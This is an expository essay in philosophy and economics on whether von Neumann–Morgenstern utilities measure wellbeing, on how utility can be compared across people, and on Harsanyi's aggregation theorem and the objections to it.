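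Sinn (1985), in *Psychophysical Laws in Risk Theory*, used Weber's law to derive the hypothesis that a person treats a gamble on a given percentage of her wealth the same way however rich she is. The derivation needs a premise connecting the changes in wealth she notices with the gambles she accepts, and opponents of Bernoulli's hypothesis would ask for a defence of that premise.

The second proposal also assumes hedonism and measures happiness by its physical basis. If happiness turned out to depend on how often certain neurons fire, or on the concentration of some hormone, we could use that rate or concentration as the scale. Nobody yet knows whether such a measure exists. Greaves also doubts that either hedonist scale would match how much improvements in happiness matter. For example, there might be far more hedonic states between two high levels of happiness than between two low levels,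 even if we judged both improvements equally important.

The third proposal treats a life's goodness as depending on dimensions such as health, housing and education, and doesn't assume hedonism. It requires separability, which means that the ranking of lives that differ in only some dimensions doesn't depend on the levels of the others. With some technical assumptions, we can then score each dimension and add the scores to get a cardinal measure of goodness. For example, if moving from one room to two exactly makes up for a certain loss of health, and moving from two rooms to four makes up for the same loss, then the two moves do equal good.

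Greaves doubts that separability holds for these dimensions. An extra room upstairs does little good for someone too ill to climb the stairs. Arrow's objection applies here too. If all the totals are positive, squaring them leaves the lives in the same order, so we need a further reason to think that the totals, rather than their squares, measure wellbeing.

Broome (1992), in *Bernoulli, Harsanyi and the Principle of Temporal Good*, applies a similar idea to different times in a life. His principle of temporal good treats lifetime good as an aggregate of the good at each time, and he argues that it leads to Bernoulli's hypothesis. Suppose one coin toss gives someone either two good years or two bad ones, while another decides only whether her one good year comes before or after her one bad year. In both prospects, each year has an even chance of being good. If prospects are equally good for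 a person whenever they are equally good for her at every time, these two are equally good, although only the first puts her lifetime total at risk. Someone who thinks such risks are bad will therefore reject the principle, as will someone who thinks an improving life is better than a worsening one.

Greaves thinks the vNM scale has an advantage over a physical scale because it comes from judgements about which prospects are better, so its steps must have some connection with what matters. Arrow's squared scale comes from the same judgements, but she considers it less natural. This is a reason to adopt the vNM scale if the ordinary meaning of "wellbeing" is compatible with several scales, as she tentatively believes. It would not persuade someone who thinks there is already a fact about how much good each dollar does.

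### Asking people how strongly they prefer things

Amartya Sen believed that we can judge the gaps directly. In an imaginary conversation that Greaves quotes, one speaker complains that he cannot relate the other's welfare numbers to behaviour, and the other replies that the numbers come from introspection. Greaves answers that claiming to find a quantity by introspection does not guarantee that it exists. Introspection could not tell us, for example, whether the Prime Minister's house is "blorg", because the word has no meaning. Ordinary judgements about wellbeing are more meaningful than that, and researchers can check whether people's answers are consistent.

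Dyer and Sarin (1981) argued in *Relative Risk Aversion* that a person's choices between gambles depend both on how strongly she prefers some outcomes to others and on her attitude to taking risks. They thought the usual measures of risk attitude confuse the two. In the published version, they proposed comparing a person's vNM function with a function for her strength of preference. We could ask the woman with no money which sum splits the range from $0 to $100 into two steps that matter equally to her. If she says $25, the strength of her preferences fully explains her caution, whereas an answer of $50 would mean that her attitude to risk explains it.

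*Strength of Preference and Risky Choice* gives conditions under which the two functions must agree. The key condition is that the strength of her preference between two acts if a coin lands heads should not depend on what both acts pay if it lands tails. Suppose we raise her prize for heads from $25 to $100. If good is proportional to money for her, we can measure the improvement by the certain sum that she values as much as each gamble:

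| Prize for tails | Value with $25 for heads | Value with $100 for heads | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $6.25 | $25 | $18.75 |
| $100 | $56.25 | $100 | $43.75 |

The improvement is worth more to her when tails pays $100 because it also removes all the risk. She therefore violates the condition, although her choices between gambles satisfy every vNM axiom. Anyone who thinks that risks to good are bad can reject the condition for the same reason.

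Whether the two functions agree in practice is an empirical question. *The Relationship Between Risk Attitude and Strength of Preference* reports a field study that measured both in two consecutive years for 253 farmers who faced uncertain prices. It found that risk attitude and strength of preference were distinct.

Abdellaoui, Barrios and Wakker (2007), in *Reconciling introspective utility with revealed preference*, thought that earlier comparisons had gone wrong by assuming expected utility. Many people's choices violate expected utility, and different ways of inferring utilities from gambles had given conflicting results. The three economists used prospect theory instead, in which people weight probabilities unevenly. For gambles between two gains, its formula is the same as in Buchak's theory, but she defends hers as rational, while prospect theory is meant to describe how people choose.

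The participants were 47 economics students in France, who each compared two gambles. One gave a one-third chance of 5,000 francs and otherwise 2,000 francs. The other gave a one-third chance of a larger prize and otherwise 1,000 francs. The researchers adjusted the larger prize until the student was indifferent between the gambles, then used it in place of the 5,000 francs and repeated the procedure. Each increase in the prize makes up for the same two-thirds chance of getting 1,000 francs instead of 2,000, so all the increases have equal utility, however the student weights the probabilities.

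The researchers also asked for direct judgements with no gambles. Starting from the student's own first step, they looked for a second increase that she preferred as strongly as the first, and so on. These are the average results in francs:

| Equal steps above 5,000 francs | From gambles | From direct judgements |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8,048 | 8,048 |
| 2 | 11,002 | 11,482 |
| 3 | 14,244 | 15,076 |
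| 4 | 18,023 | 19,268 |
| 5 | 22,165 | 24,210 |
| 6 | 26,810 | 30,161 |

The first step is the same by design. None of the other five differences was statistically significant, with *p*-values between 0.118 and 0.211.

For 34 of the students, the researchers also found the certain sum that each considered as good as a two-thirds chance of the top prize and a one-third chance of 5,000 francs. The average was 13,329 francs. Under expected utility, this sum should be four of the six steps up the scale, which the earlier gambles had put at about 18,000 francs. Previous studies had found that people typically treat a two-thirds chance as about 51 percent. With this correction, the sum should be just over three steps up, and the remaining difference was no longer significant.

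The apparent benefit of money depends heavily on the choice of theory. Abdellaoui and colleagues fitted curves to each student's answers. On the median curve from the first set of gambles, going from 10,000 to 20,000 francs adds about 1.7 times as much utility as going from 5,000 to 10,000. If we assume expected utility and use the two-thirds gambles, it adds only about 0.8 times as much. Using this second method to measure the benefit of money would greatly exaggerate how fast the benefit of each extra franc declines.

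The agreement between gambles and direct judgements is less secure. A study of 47 students could easily miss a moderate difference, and the direct judgements were higher at all five points, by about 12 percent at the top. The researchers suggest that students gave too much weight to the first step because they used it as a reference. They also suggest that the first set of gambles may have prompted students to judge how strongly they preferred each increase. The sums were hypothetical, and the data were too noisy to test whether the two measures matched for each individual. A 1999 study by Stalmeier and Bezembinder found similar agreement, again using prospect theory, when people evaluated how much of their time they would spend with migraine.

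Even if the agreement is real, it gives Bernoulli's hypothesis only limited support. The utilities that matched the direct judgements came from prospect theory, and people who weight probabilities unevenly do not have vNM utilities. The judgements were also about how strongly the students preferred sums of money, which may differ from how much good the money would do them.

### Turning down small bets

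Rabin's theorem gives a further reason not to explain every cautious choice by the declining benefit of money. Suppose someone would turn down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 however rich she was, and that a concave vNM function of her total wealth explains this. We can divide her wealth into $110 blocks. Since she would turn down the bet at the end of any block, the next $110 must add less utility than the last $100, so each dollar in the next block adds, on average, less than 10/11 as much utility as each of those hundred dollars. Because the function is concave, those hundred dollars add no more utility per dollar than the whole block they belong to. The average utility of a dollar therefore falls by at least one-eleventh from each block to the next.

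If a dollar in the last block adds 1 unit of utility on average, then all the money she could ever win adds less than

110 × [10/11 + (10/11)² + (10/11)³ + …] = 1,100

Losing $880, which is eight blocks, would cost her at least

110 × (1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1⁷) ≈ 1,258

She would therefore refuse an even chance of losing $880 or winning a billion dollars. Hardly anyone is that cautious, although turning down the smaller bet seems normal. Rabin concludes that expected utility theory is an "utterly implausible" explanation of noticeable caution about small stakes.

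The declining benefit of money is just as implausible an explanation. It would mean that if she became $11,000 richer, an extra dollar would do her less than a ten-thousandth as much good as a dollar does now. It does not help to say that good is proportional to money and that she dislikes risks to her good, because the calculation applies to the vNM function whatever makes it concave. The theorem is less of a problem when the stakes are large. Someone who insures her house may well do so because losing it would hurt her far more than an equal gain would help.

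*Calibration Results for Non‐Expected Utility Theories* (Safra and Segal, 2008) shows that similar arguments apply to other general theories of choice under risk, so replacing expected utility is not enough.

Another response, which *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (Schechter, 2006) attributes to Cox and Sadiraj, is that the problem affects a utility function defined over wealth but not one defined over income. If utility depends on the amount won or lost, turning down the small bet at every level of wealth no longer implies that utility flattens steadily as wealth grows. But the utility of a person with $50,000 could then depend on whether she had just won or lost $100. Such a function does not measure how much good it does her to have $50,000, though it might reflect how much she enjoys winning and hates losing.

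## Comparing and adding utilities across people

Even if vNM utilities measure each person's own wellbeing perfectly, we cannot use them alone to compare one person's gains with another's. Suppose Ann and Bob are choosing a holiday together. Ann gives a utility of 1 to a walking holiday and 0 to a week at the beach. Bob gives 0 to walking and 0.6 to the beach. He gives 1 to a cruise that they can't afford, and he is indifferent between the beach and a gamble with a 60 percent chance of the cruise and a 40 percent chance of walking. If we add their utilities, walking wins by 1 to 0.6.

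But the unit of Bob's scale is arbitrary, so we can double all his numbers. The beach then wins by 1.2 to 1, although Ann's and Bob's preferences haven't changed.

Greaves calls a quantity "i-cardinal" if it is cardinal for each person separately, and "co-cardinal" if people's scales also share a unit, as their heights do. Utilities we derive separately from Ann's gambles and Bob's gambles are only i-cardinal, and Greaves concludes that their sum is not well defined.

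If wellbeing has a common unit, it cannot be the same quantity as these vNM utilities, though the two can agree within each life. Suppose that Bernoulli's hypothesis is true of both Ann and Bob, and that one unit on Ann's original scale corresponds to one unit of wellbeing, while one unit on Bob's corresponds to three. Compared with walking, the beach would give Bob 1.8 units more wellbeing and Ann one unit less, so it has the greater total wellbeing. Adding the original utilities favours walking, because it gives Bob's wellbeing only a third of the weight of Ann's.

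### Comparing gains and comparing levels

Different rules for choosing between outcomes need different comparisons between people. To add utilities, we must compare the size of one person's gain with that of another's loss. To apply the maximin rule, which favours the outcome whose worst-off person is best off, we must say who is worse off than whom. The philosopher Christian List calls the first a comparison of units and the second a comparison of levels. Following his *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* (2002), the table shows which changes of scale leave each rule's choice the same, using new numbers for Ann and Bob.

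| Scale | Walking | Beach | Larger sum | Better by maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | Ann 16, Bob 0 | Ann 9, Bob 4 | Walking (16 to 13) | Beach (4 to 0) |
| Bob's numbers raised by 10 | Ann 16, Bob 10 | Ann 9, Bob 14 | Walking (26 to 23) | Walking (10 to 9) |
| Square roots of all the original numbers | Ann 4, Bob 0 | Ann 3, Bob 2 | Beach (5 to 4) | Beach (2 to 0) |

Raising Bob's numbers by 10 changes who is worse off but leaves every gain and loss the same size, so the sum still favours walking. A utilitarian therefore doesn't need to know whether Ann is better off than Bob. Taking the square root of all four numbers keeps them in the same order, so maximin still favours the beach even though the sizes of the gains change, and someone who follows maximin doesn't need to know how much either person would gain.

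Comparisons between people are hard to avoid altogether. In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that, when there are at least three options, no method of combining people's preferences into a collective ranking meets four modest conditions. The method must work whatever people prefer. If everyone ranks one option above another, the method must too. Its ranking of two options must depend only on people's attitudes to those two, and no single person's preferences may always prevail. As List explains, replacing each person's ranking with cardinal utilities does not help if we still can't compare people. Some methods do meet all four conditions if we can compare units or levels of utility across people, or even if we can only tell whether each person is above or below a zero that means the same for everyone, such as the line between pleasure and pain.

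### Robbins's argument

The British economist Lionel Robbins argued in 1932 that comparing different people's satisfactions has no scientific basis. Introspection, he wrote, "does not enable A to measure what is going on in B's mind", and he saw no other way to make the comparison. Jevons had already explained why observing behaviour wouldn't help. One mind might be a thousand times more sensitive than another, but if all its pleasures and pains were magnified equally, its owner would make the same trade-offs and nobody could discover the difference.

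This argument concerns feelings, and it is strongest when "utility" means pleasure. If utility is only an index of preference, Robbins's conclusion is still right, but the privacy of the mind has little to do with it. Even a mind-reader who knew that Ann ranks walking above the beach and Bob ranks the beach above walking could not use those rankings to compare their utilities. Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, holds that Robbins was largely right about ordinal utility, but for the wrong reasons. If utility means wellbeing, the force of the argument depends on what wellbeing is. An objective-list theorist can compare two people's health and education without looking into their minds, but still has to decide how much each contributes to a good life.

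Robbins's position was milder than his reputation suggests. In a 1938 comment, reprinted in Robbins (1997), *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, he called the practical implications of his disagreement with the economist Roy Harrod "very slender". According to Mises Wire, he did not dismiss comparisons between people as meaningless.

The obvious reply to Robbins is that people compare one another's wellbeing all the time, and some of their comparisons are hard to doubt. In *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, Greaves and Lederman (2016) take it as given that their own lives are better for them than the average Roman slave's life was for the slave, and that someone who gives $5 for a mosquito net loses far less than a child can expect to gain from protection against malaria. Economists who try to avoid such judgements often approve a policy if the winners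 could compensate the losers in money and still come out ahead. Greaves and Lederman object that this test in effect assumes that an extra dollar does everyone equal good, rich or poor, which is itself an implausible comparison between people.

Our confidence in these judgements does not explain what justifies them. List compares the problem with translation. When a stranger says a word each time a rabbit runs past, we translate the word as "rabbit", although the philosopher W. V. Quine argued that "undetached rabbit part" could also fit everything the stranger does. Likewise, if two people wince, cry out and choose in the same way, we assume that they feel the same pain. Harsanyi defended this assumption as ordinary scientific method, since scientists do not assume hidden differences without a reason. A sceptic can reply that the evidence gives us no reason to assume hidden sameness either.

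List thinks we can settle comparisons by convention, as translators do, when the evidence does not determine them. This defence works best for people who respond alike. If Ann screams and Bob only grimaces, we also need to know whether he is in less pain or merely better at hiding it. We can look at his heart rate, or at how he behaves when he thinks he is alone, but all such evidence relies on the assumption that similar signs mean similar feelings. That assumption is reasonable for two adults with similar nervous systems and less so for a person and an octopus.

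Some economists want their colleagues to accept comparisons of utility between people. Ng (1997) grants that the move from feelings to preferences and choices made economics more objective, but argues that economists took it too far and became unable to deal with many important problems. Doubts about adding utilities are nearly as old as utilitarianism. Binmore (2009), in *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, opens with Bentham's remark that someone who adds different people's happiness "might as well pretend to add 20 apples to 20 pears". Bentham nevertheless told his readers to add happiness this way.

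### Giving everyone the same range

If preferences are all we have, we might still construct a common unit from them. The simplest proposal, the zero-one rule, sets each person's worst outcome to 0 and best to 1. Another proposal rescales each person's utilities to have the same variance, a measure of how widely numbers spread around their average. Unlike the zero-one rule, this takes account of all the outcomes, not just the best and worst. Greaves and Lederman cite a version by Owen Cotton-Barratt, William MacAskill and Toby Ord, who were comparing moral theories.

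Both rules depend on which outcomes we include. Suppose the holiday has its original utilities and Ann likes the cruise exactly as much as the beach. Winter camping is now also an option, and Bob finds it exactly as bad as walking. Ann hates camping so much that she is indifferent between the beach and an even chance of walking or camping. The table shows how much Ann gains if they go walking instead of to the beach, and how much Bob gains if they go to the beach instead of walking. For the equal-variance rule, I have set everyone's variance to 1.

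| Holidays included | Ann's gain, zero-one | Bob's gain, zero-one | Ann's gain, equal variance | Bob's gain, equal variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and beach | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| The same, plus the cruise | 1 | 0.6 | 2.12 | 1.46 |
| The same, plus camping | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| The same, with camping listed as two identical campsites | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.34 | 1.46 |

Ann's and Bob's feelings about walking and the beach stay the same throughout, but the ranking of the two holidays changes with the other options included. With only these two holidays, they tie. Including a cruise that Ann and Bob can't afford makes walking better under both rules. Including camping, which neither of them would choose, makes the beach better under the zero-one rule and produces an exact tie under equal variance. Counting the campsites separately then makes the beach better under equal variance.

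Hausman defends the zero-one rule by arguing that the scale should cover everything a person has ever conceived of, not just the options she currently faces. A new brochure then makes no difference to her scale unless it describes something she had never imagined. He also claims that anyone who identifies wellbeing with preference satisfaction has to accept the rule, provided that people's preferences have a cardinal representation with a top and a bottom. If Ann and Bob are both at the top of their rankings, the world is exactly as each of them wants it. Anyone who says that Bob is still better off must mean something other than preference satisfaction, perhaps the intensity of his feelings. The same goes for two people at the bottom, since neither has any preference satisfaction to compare.

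The rule has the strange consequence that someone who is good at imagining bliss counts as worse off than someone with the same life and less imagination, because her actual life sits lower on her scale. Hausman still thinks the rule is the only correct way to compare how well people's preferences are satisfied. But he finds its results ethically unacceptable, so he concludes that wellbeing must be something other than preference satisfaction. Ruth Weintraub replied in a 1996 note with the same title that his arguments for the rule fail. She added that requiring a theory of wellbeing to permit ethically acceptable comparisons, as he does, would also count against other plausible theories.

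Hausman's argument is strong against anyone who claims that wellbeing is only a position in a ranking, but weaker against a theorist who thinks preferences also have strengths that we can compare between people. On her view, a man who is never much pleased or upset may have less at stake between his best and worst outcomes than a woman with passionate hopes and fears. Neither rule reflects that difference, because both assign everyone the same spread. In an online discussion of Hausman's article, one reader objected that the zero-one rule would make a bacterium's move from its worst state to its best as good as a person's. Another replied that this follows only if bacteria have preferences that matter morally. Giving everyone the same range may be a fair way to share influence over a decision, much as each voter gets one vote, but that would not make it a measure of how much each person gains.

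We could instead fix the unit with conditions of life that are the same for everyone. List suggests choosing a state of deprivation and a state of plenty, and assuming that moving from the first to the second benefits everyone equally. Combined with vNM utilities, this gives a common unit. But he presents the assumption as a moral stipulation, and it would be a poor one for someone whose illness makes deprivation especially painful. Argenziano and Gilboa (2016), in *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market*, propose the unit that Allais used within a single life, the smallest difference a person can notice. If we counted all such differences equally, people who notice finer differences would have more units between the same two outcomes, whether or not they cared more about which one they got.

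### Imagining someone else's life

Harsanyi tried to derive comparisons between people from preferences about being different people. Ann can ask whether she would rather be herself at the beach, with her own tastes, or Bob on a walking holiday, with his. Philosophers call her answer an extended preference. If she can rank all such lives, she has placed her situation and Bob's on one scale. If she can also rank gambles over those lives, the vNM method gives that scale a common unit.

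However, Bob might rank the same lives differently, and we would have no reason to use Ann's scale instead of his. Harsanyi argued that everyone's extended preferences must agree once we describe the lives fully enough. People want different things because of their genes and upbringing, so he proposed including these causes in the description of each life.

Broome replies that this treats a cause of preference as an object of preference, the same mistake as inferring a liking for old age from a formula that only shows how age affects taste. He says he would rather be an academic, with an academic's characteristics, than a financial adviser with an adviser's, because an academic has some chance of contributing to knowledge, which he values. He expects a financial adviser to have the opposite preference. Broome knows that he would care less about knowledge if he had lived the adviser's life,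 and he can include that fact when he describes that life. But his own history still shapes the values he uses to compare the two lives.

We can write a person's extended utility function as *U*(life; causes), where "life" is any of the lives she is comparing and "causes" are what shaped her own preferences. Harsanyi is right that one such function could cover everybody, but it gives a separate ranking of lives for each set of causes, and nothing in it combines those rankings into one. Broome thinks people whose rankings differ need not be irrational or badly informed, since they may simply give different weights to different goods. He has no doubt that we can compare people's wellbeing, but he concludes that we must base the comparison on something other than preferences.

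Greaves and Lederman agree that Harsanyi's argument fails, although they defend extended preferences as perfectly intelligible. They add that anyone building a preference-satisfaction theory from such preferences faces three unattractive choices. Suppose the academic thinks so little of an adviser's values that she would want to live as an academic even if she had them. If the theory counts this preference, it may rank the adviser's possible lives differently from how the adviser does, which contradicts the idea that getting what you want makes your life better.

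The theorist could avoid this by saying that one life is at least as good as another only if no rational and informed person strictly prefers the other. Then a single such person who regarded education as a curse could stop us from saying that Ann is better off than Bob because she has more of it. Or the theorist could define rational people as those whose preferences match the truth about which lives are better. All rational people would then agree, but the theory would be circular, because it also explains which lives are better by what rational people prefer.

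Greaves and Lederman suggest looking instead at strength of desire. We say that one child wants another scoop of ice cream more than her brother does, and they think there might be basic facts that make such claims true. Nobody has worked this view out in detail. To succeed, it would have to add something that a ranking of outcomes or gambles does not contain.

### The utility monster

Nozick objected to utilitarianism by imagining a "utility monster", a creature that gains far more utility from consuming things than other people lose by giving them up. If the right outcome is the one with the greatest total utility, the rest of us should apparently sacrifice ourselves to the monster.

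Suppose utility is pleasure and pleasure has a common unit. If a meal gives the monster 1,000 units and would give a hungry person 10, the total is higher when the monster eats. The example is coherent even if no such creature exists, and also if utility means wellbeing, provided one individual's wellbeing can rise by far more than another's. Jevons's person with a thousandfold sensitivity is such a monster. List notes that if Jevons was right, the same evidence would fit both this person and an ordinary one. We would then be unable to tell which of them to feed.

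If utility is only an index of one individual's preferences, there is no fact about whether the monster gains more than Ann loses. We can multiply the monster's utilities by 1,000 without changing what it prefers, and we can do the same with Ann's. The example therefore cannot show that adding up utilities would require Ann to give the monster anything.

The zero-one rule allows comparisons between people, but it excludes the monster from the start, because no creature can gain more than 1 by moving from its worst outcome to its best. This does not solve the problem for a utilitarian who cares about pleasure. If the monster would enjoy the meal a hundred times as much as a hungry person would, rescaling its preferences does not change that enjoyment.

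## Harsanyi's argument from expected utility to utilitarianism

Bentham told his readers to add up an act's good and bad effects on everyone. He never explained why they should simply add, instead of giving extra weight to people who are badly off. John Stuart Mill offered little more explanation. He wrote that each person's happiness is a good to that person and that the general happiness is "therefore, a good to the aggregate of all persons".

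In the 1950s John Harsanyi used vNM utilities to supply the missing argument for utilitarianism. He proved that overall good is a sum of individual utilities. None of his premises, which concern risk and what is good for individuals, involves adding. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call this a strong candidate for the last century's most important contribution to ethical theory. Many critics accept the proof but deny that the utilities he added measure wellbeing.

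### Why the utilities add up

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem applies to a fixed group of people. We rank prospects by how good they are for each person, and again by how good they are overall. Harsanyi wrote about preferences, but Greaves and others restate the theorem in terms of goodness.

The theorem has three premises. The first two are that each person's ranking of prospects satisfies the vNM axioms and that the overall ranking does too. The third, ex ante Pareto, is that if one prospect is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and better overall if it is also better for someone. "Ex ante" means that we compare the prospects before anyone knows the outcome. Given these premises, we can choose a vNM scale for each person so that one prospect is better overall than another exactly when its sum of expected utilities is higher.

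An example with two people shows why. Ann would like piano lessons and Bob would like a bicycle, and we can toss a coin in either of two ways:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Together | Ann gets lessons and Bob gets a bicycle | Neither gets anything |
| Apart | Only Ann gets her gift | Only Bob gets his gift |

Either way, Ann has an even chance of lessons and Bob has an even chance of a bicycle. The two tosses are therefore equally good for each of them and, by ex ante Pareto, equally good overall. Since the overall ranking satisfies the vNM axioms, it has a utility function of its own, *G*, and

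½*G*(both gifts) + ½*G*(neither) = ½*G*(lessons only) + ½*G*(bicycle only)

The zero of a vNM scale is arbitrary, so we can set *G*(neither) at 0. Doubling both sides gives

*G*(both gifts) = *G*(lessons only) + *G*(bicycle only)

We still have to connect *G* with Ann's own utility. Suppose that the best gift for her would be a piano, and that lessons are exactly as good for her as a 70 percent chance of a piano. If nothing has a utility of 0 for her and a piano has a utility of 1, lessons have a utility of 0.7. As long as Bob gets nothing in any case, the lessons and the gamble are equally good for both people, so they are equally good overall. *G*(lessons only) must then be 0.7 times *G*(piano only). The same reasoning works for every other gift to Ann and every gift to Bob, so

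*G* = *k*ₐ*u*ₐ + *k*ᵦ*u*ᵦ

Here *u*ₐ and *u*ᵦ are Ann's and Bob's utilities, *k*ₐ is the overall utility of giving Ann a piano, and *k*ᵦ is the overall utility of giving Bob his own best gift. Because the unit of each person's scale is arbitrary, we can multiply Ann's utilities by *k*ₐ and Bob's by *k*ᵦ, so that *G* is simply the sum of the rescaled utilities.

The addition comes from averaging over heads and tails. Ex ante Pareto then lets us replace a chance that two people benefit at once with chances that each benefits alone. The proof also assumes that any gift to Ann can be combined with any gift to Bob. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk report that Harsanyi made this assumption explicit only in 1992, but they consider it harmless because ethics can cover merely possible situations.

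The theorem does not determine how *k*ₐ compares with *k*ᵦ. Greaves accepts that Harsanyi has therefore established at most a weighted utilitarianism, in which one person's wellbeing might count for more than another's. If we can compare levels of wellbeing between people, we can rule out unequal weights by adding a principle of impartiality, under which swapping Ann's level with Bob's makes the outcome neither better nor worse. Harsanyi thought his theorem was useful even if the evidence could not settle such comparisons. He argued that just as a rational person must act as if she assigned probabilities to uncertain events, a rational and impartial person must act as if she compared people's utilities.

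Harsanyi had published a different argument in 1953, based on an imagined observer who has an equal chance of becoming each member of society, with that person's tastes and circumstances. On this view, one prospect is morally better than another exactly when a rational observer in that position would prefer it. The observer satisfies the vNM axioms, and when she imagines being Ann, she ranks prospects by how good they are for Ann. If Ann and Bob are the whole society, she values an outcome at half the utility of being Ann in it plus half the utility of being Bob, which ranks outcomes in the same order as the sum. John Rawls later popularized a similar device but argued that people who did not know their place in society would follow maximin. Harsanyi's observer uses ordinary expected utility, so her attitude to the risk of becoming one person rather than another determines how much inequality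 she will accept.

### Doubts about the premises

The economist Peter Diamond objected in 1967 to applying expected utility theory to overall good. Suppose Ann and Bob equally need a single dose of medicine, so giving it to Ann is exactly as good as giving it to Bob. The independence axiom then implies that tossing a coin for the medicine is no better than handing it to Ann. Diamond thought the coin toss was better because it gives Bob a fair chance.

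A defender of the axiom can answer that going without medicine after losing a fair toss is a different outcome from going without because nobody considered you. This is plausible if unfair treatment is bad for Bob, since the unfairness then lowers his utility. If unfairness is bad without being bad for anyone, overall good depends on something besides the good of individuals, which the Pareto premise was meant to exclude. Harsanyi asked in the title of a 1975 paper whether welfare economists have "a special exemption from Bayesian rationality". He thought they did not, and that anyone who must obey the axioms in her own affairs must also obey them when judging for society.

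Egalitarians have a reason to reject ex ante Pareto instead. In the coin tosses for lessons and a bicycle, Together always leaves Ann and Bob equally well off, while Apart always leaves one of them ahead. Someone who thinks inequality is bad in itself will prefer Together, even though the two tosses are equally good for each of them. Prioritarians think that benefits count for more the worse off their recipients are, but they do not care how one person fares compared with another, so they can agree that the tosses are equally good and accept everything in the proof.

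Another doubt about ex ante Pareto arises when people disagree about the facts. Ann and Bob might both welcome a bet for their life savings because each is sure of winning, so their agreement depends on at least one of them being wrong. Greaves reports that Philippe Mongin and Claude d'Aspremont rejected the principle for this kind of reason, arguing that people are sovereign about their tastes but that their factual beliefs deserve less deference. The objection doesn't affect Harsanyi's theorem when everyone uses the same probabilities, as with a coin toss, but it makes the theorem harder to apply to most political decisions.

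### What the sum adds up

Suppose we accept all three premises. Suppose also that wellbeing comes in definite amounts, that we can compare these amounts between people, and that each person's vNM utility is the square root of her wellbeing. Here are three outcomes for Ann and Bob:

| Ann's and Bob's wellbeing | Total wellbeing | Sum of vNM utilities |
|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 100 | 14.1 |
| 100 and 0 | 100 | 10 |
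| 25 and 25 | 50 | 10 |

A utilitarian adds up wellbeing and so must judge the first two outcomes equally good. Under Harsanyi's theorem, we add up utilities instead, and their sum is higher when each person has 50 units of wellbeing. The unequal outcome would be as good only if the luckier person had 200 units. This ranking is prioritarian because the square root rises more slowly at higher levels of wellbeing.

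But if we use the word "wellbeing" for the square root instead, Ann and Bob have about 7.1 each in the first outcome, and 10 and 0 in the second. The lives and their ranking are the same as before, but the ranking is now utilitarian, because ranking outcomes by their sum of utilities is the same as ranking them by their sum of wellbeing.

The third row shows what the theorem does establish. For someone whose utility is the square root of her wellbeing, 25 units for certain are as good as an even chance of 100 or 0. The theorem implies that giving 25 units to each of two such people is as good as giving 100 to one and nothing to the other. As Gustafsson and Kowalczyk emphasise, the theorem links the right attitude to inequality with the right attitude to risk. Harsanyi's premises lead to utilitarianism if people should be neutral about risks to their own wellbeing, and to prioritarianism if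 they should dislike such risks.

Amartya Sen pressed this objection in the 1970s. Harsanyi's 1975 defence relied on the claim that vNM utilities show how important a person's various goals are to her. In 1976 Sen called these numbers "V-values" and agreed that, on Harsanyi's premises, the V-values of social welfare must be a linear combination of the V-values of individual welfare. But he added that people who discuss welfare have "no obligation to talk about V-values only". A person who says that social welfare is not a simple sum of individual welfares may be using "welfare" to mean something other than V-values.

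Harsanyi answered in 1977 that Sen wanted to rank policies as a utilitarian would while "carefully disguising the fact that we are utilitarians". He saw nothing to gain from this "cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves, who otherwise sides with Harsanyi, says he plainly missed the point. In the square-root example, someone using Sen's vocabulary ranks the outcomes exactly as Harsanyi does, but she can also say that Ann's wellbeing is 100 and that doubling it would less than double the good, which she could not say in Harsanyi's vocabulary.

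The economist John Weymark developed the objection in 1991. The representation theorem proves that we can represent a person's ranking by averaging some function *u*, and Harsanyi's theorem adds up these functions across people. But *e*ᵘ ranks outcomes in the same order as *u*, so we could use it for each person and multiply instead of adding. Multiplying *e* to the power of Ann's utility by *e* to the power of Bob's gives *e* to the power of their sum, so the product ranks outcomes in the same order as the sum. We wouldn't conclude from this that overall good is a product of people's wellbeing. To conclude that it is a sum, we need a reason to think that the functions we can average are the ones that measure wellbeing, and neither theorem provides one.

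Harsanyi also used an argument without gambles that the economist Marcus Fleming had published in 1952. It assumes that when a choice affects only two people, its merits do not depend on how well off everyone else is. With at least three people and some technical conditions, we can divide each person's possible gains into steps that do equal moral good, and rank outcomes by counting steps. But the steps are equal in moral good by definition, and may not be equal in wellbeing. Prioritarianism also satisfies the assumption about unaffected people, so the argument cannot support utilitarianism over prioritarianism.

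### Attempts to connect utility with wellbeing

We could add Bernoulli's hypothesis as a fourth premise. Marc Fleurbaey and Philippe Mongin (2016), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, follow a similar strategy. They introduce a separate quantity for a person's true wellbeing and then look for axioms that tie it to vNM utility. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk cite them for one such principle. Suppose a fair coin decides the outcome of each of two gambles, and replacing one gamble with the other raises a person's wellbeing if the coin lands heads and lowers it if the coin lands tails. The principle says that the gambles are equally good for her exactly when the gain and the loss are the same size.

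The square-root example violates this principle. An even chance of 100 or 0 is as good as 25 for certain, but taking the gamble instead of the certain 25 means either gaining 75 or losing 25. Anyone who accepts the principle must therefore deny that utility is the square root of wellbeing. Anyone who uses this strategy concedes that Harsanyi's own premises are not enough. Sen can also reject the added principle, since a person who thinks risks to wellbeing are bad has no reason to accept it.

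Broome's argument that a greater amount of wellbeing is simply one that counts for more was weak when applied to one person's gambles, because risk might itself be bad. Harsanyi's theorem strengthens the argument by also covering cases without risk. In the table, 25 for each person is as good as 100 for Ann and nothing for Bob, so Ann's gain from 25 to 100 exactly balances Bob's loss from 25 to 0. The same two changes also balance when they are the possible results of a coin toss for one person. In both cases, vNM utility gives the right size for each change.

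Someone who still thinks that Ann's gain is three times as large as Bob's loss must explain why it never counts for more. The badness of risk cannot be the whole explanation, because the outcomes for Ann and Bob involve no risk. A prioritarian can answer that a benefit of a given size matters less when it goes to someone who is already well off. This answer is incompatible with Broome's suggestion about what "greater" means, because it allows a larger benefit to count for less. But the prioritarian must then explain how to measure a benefit apart from how much it counts.

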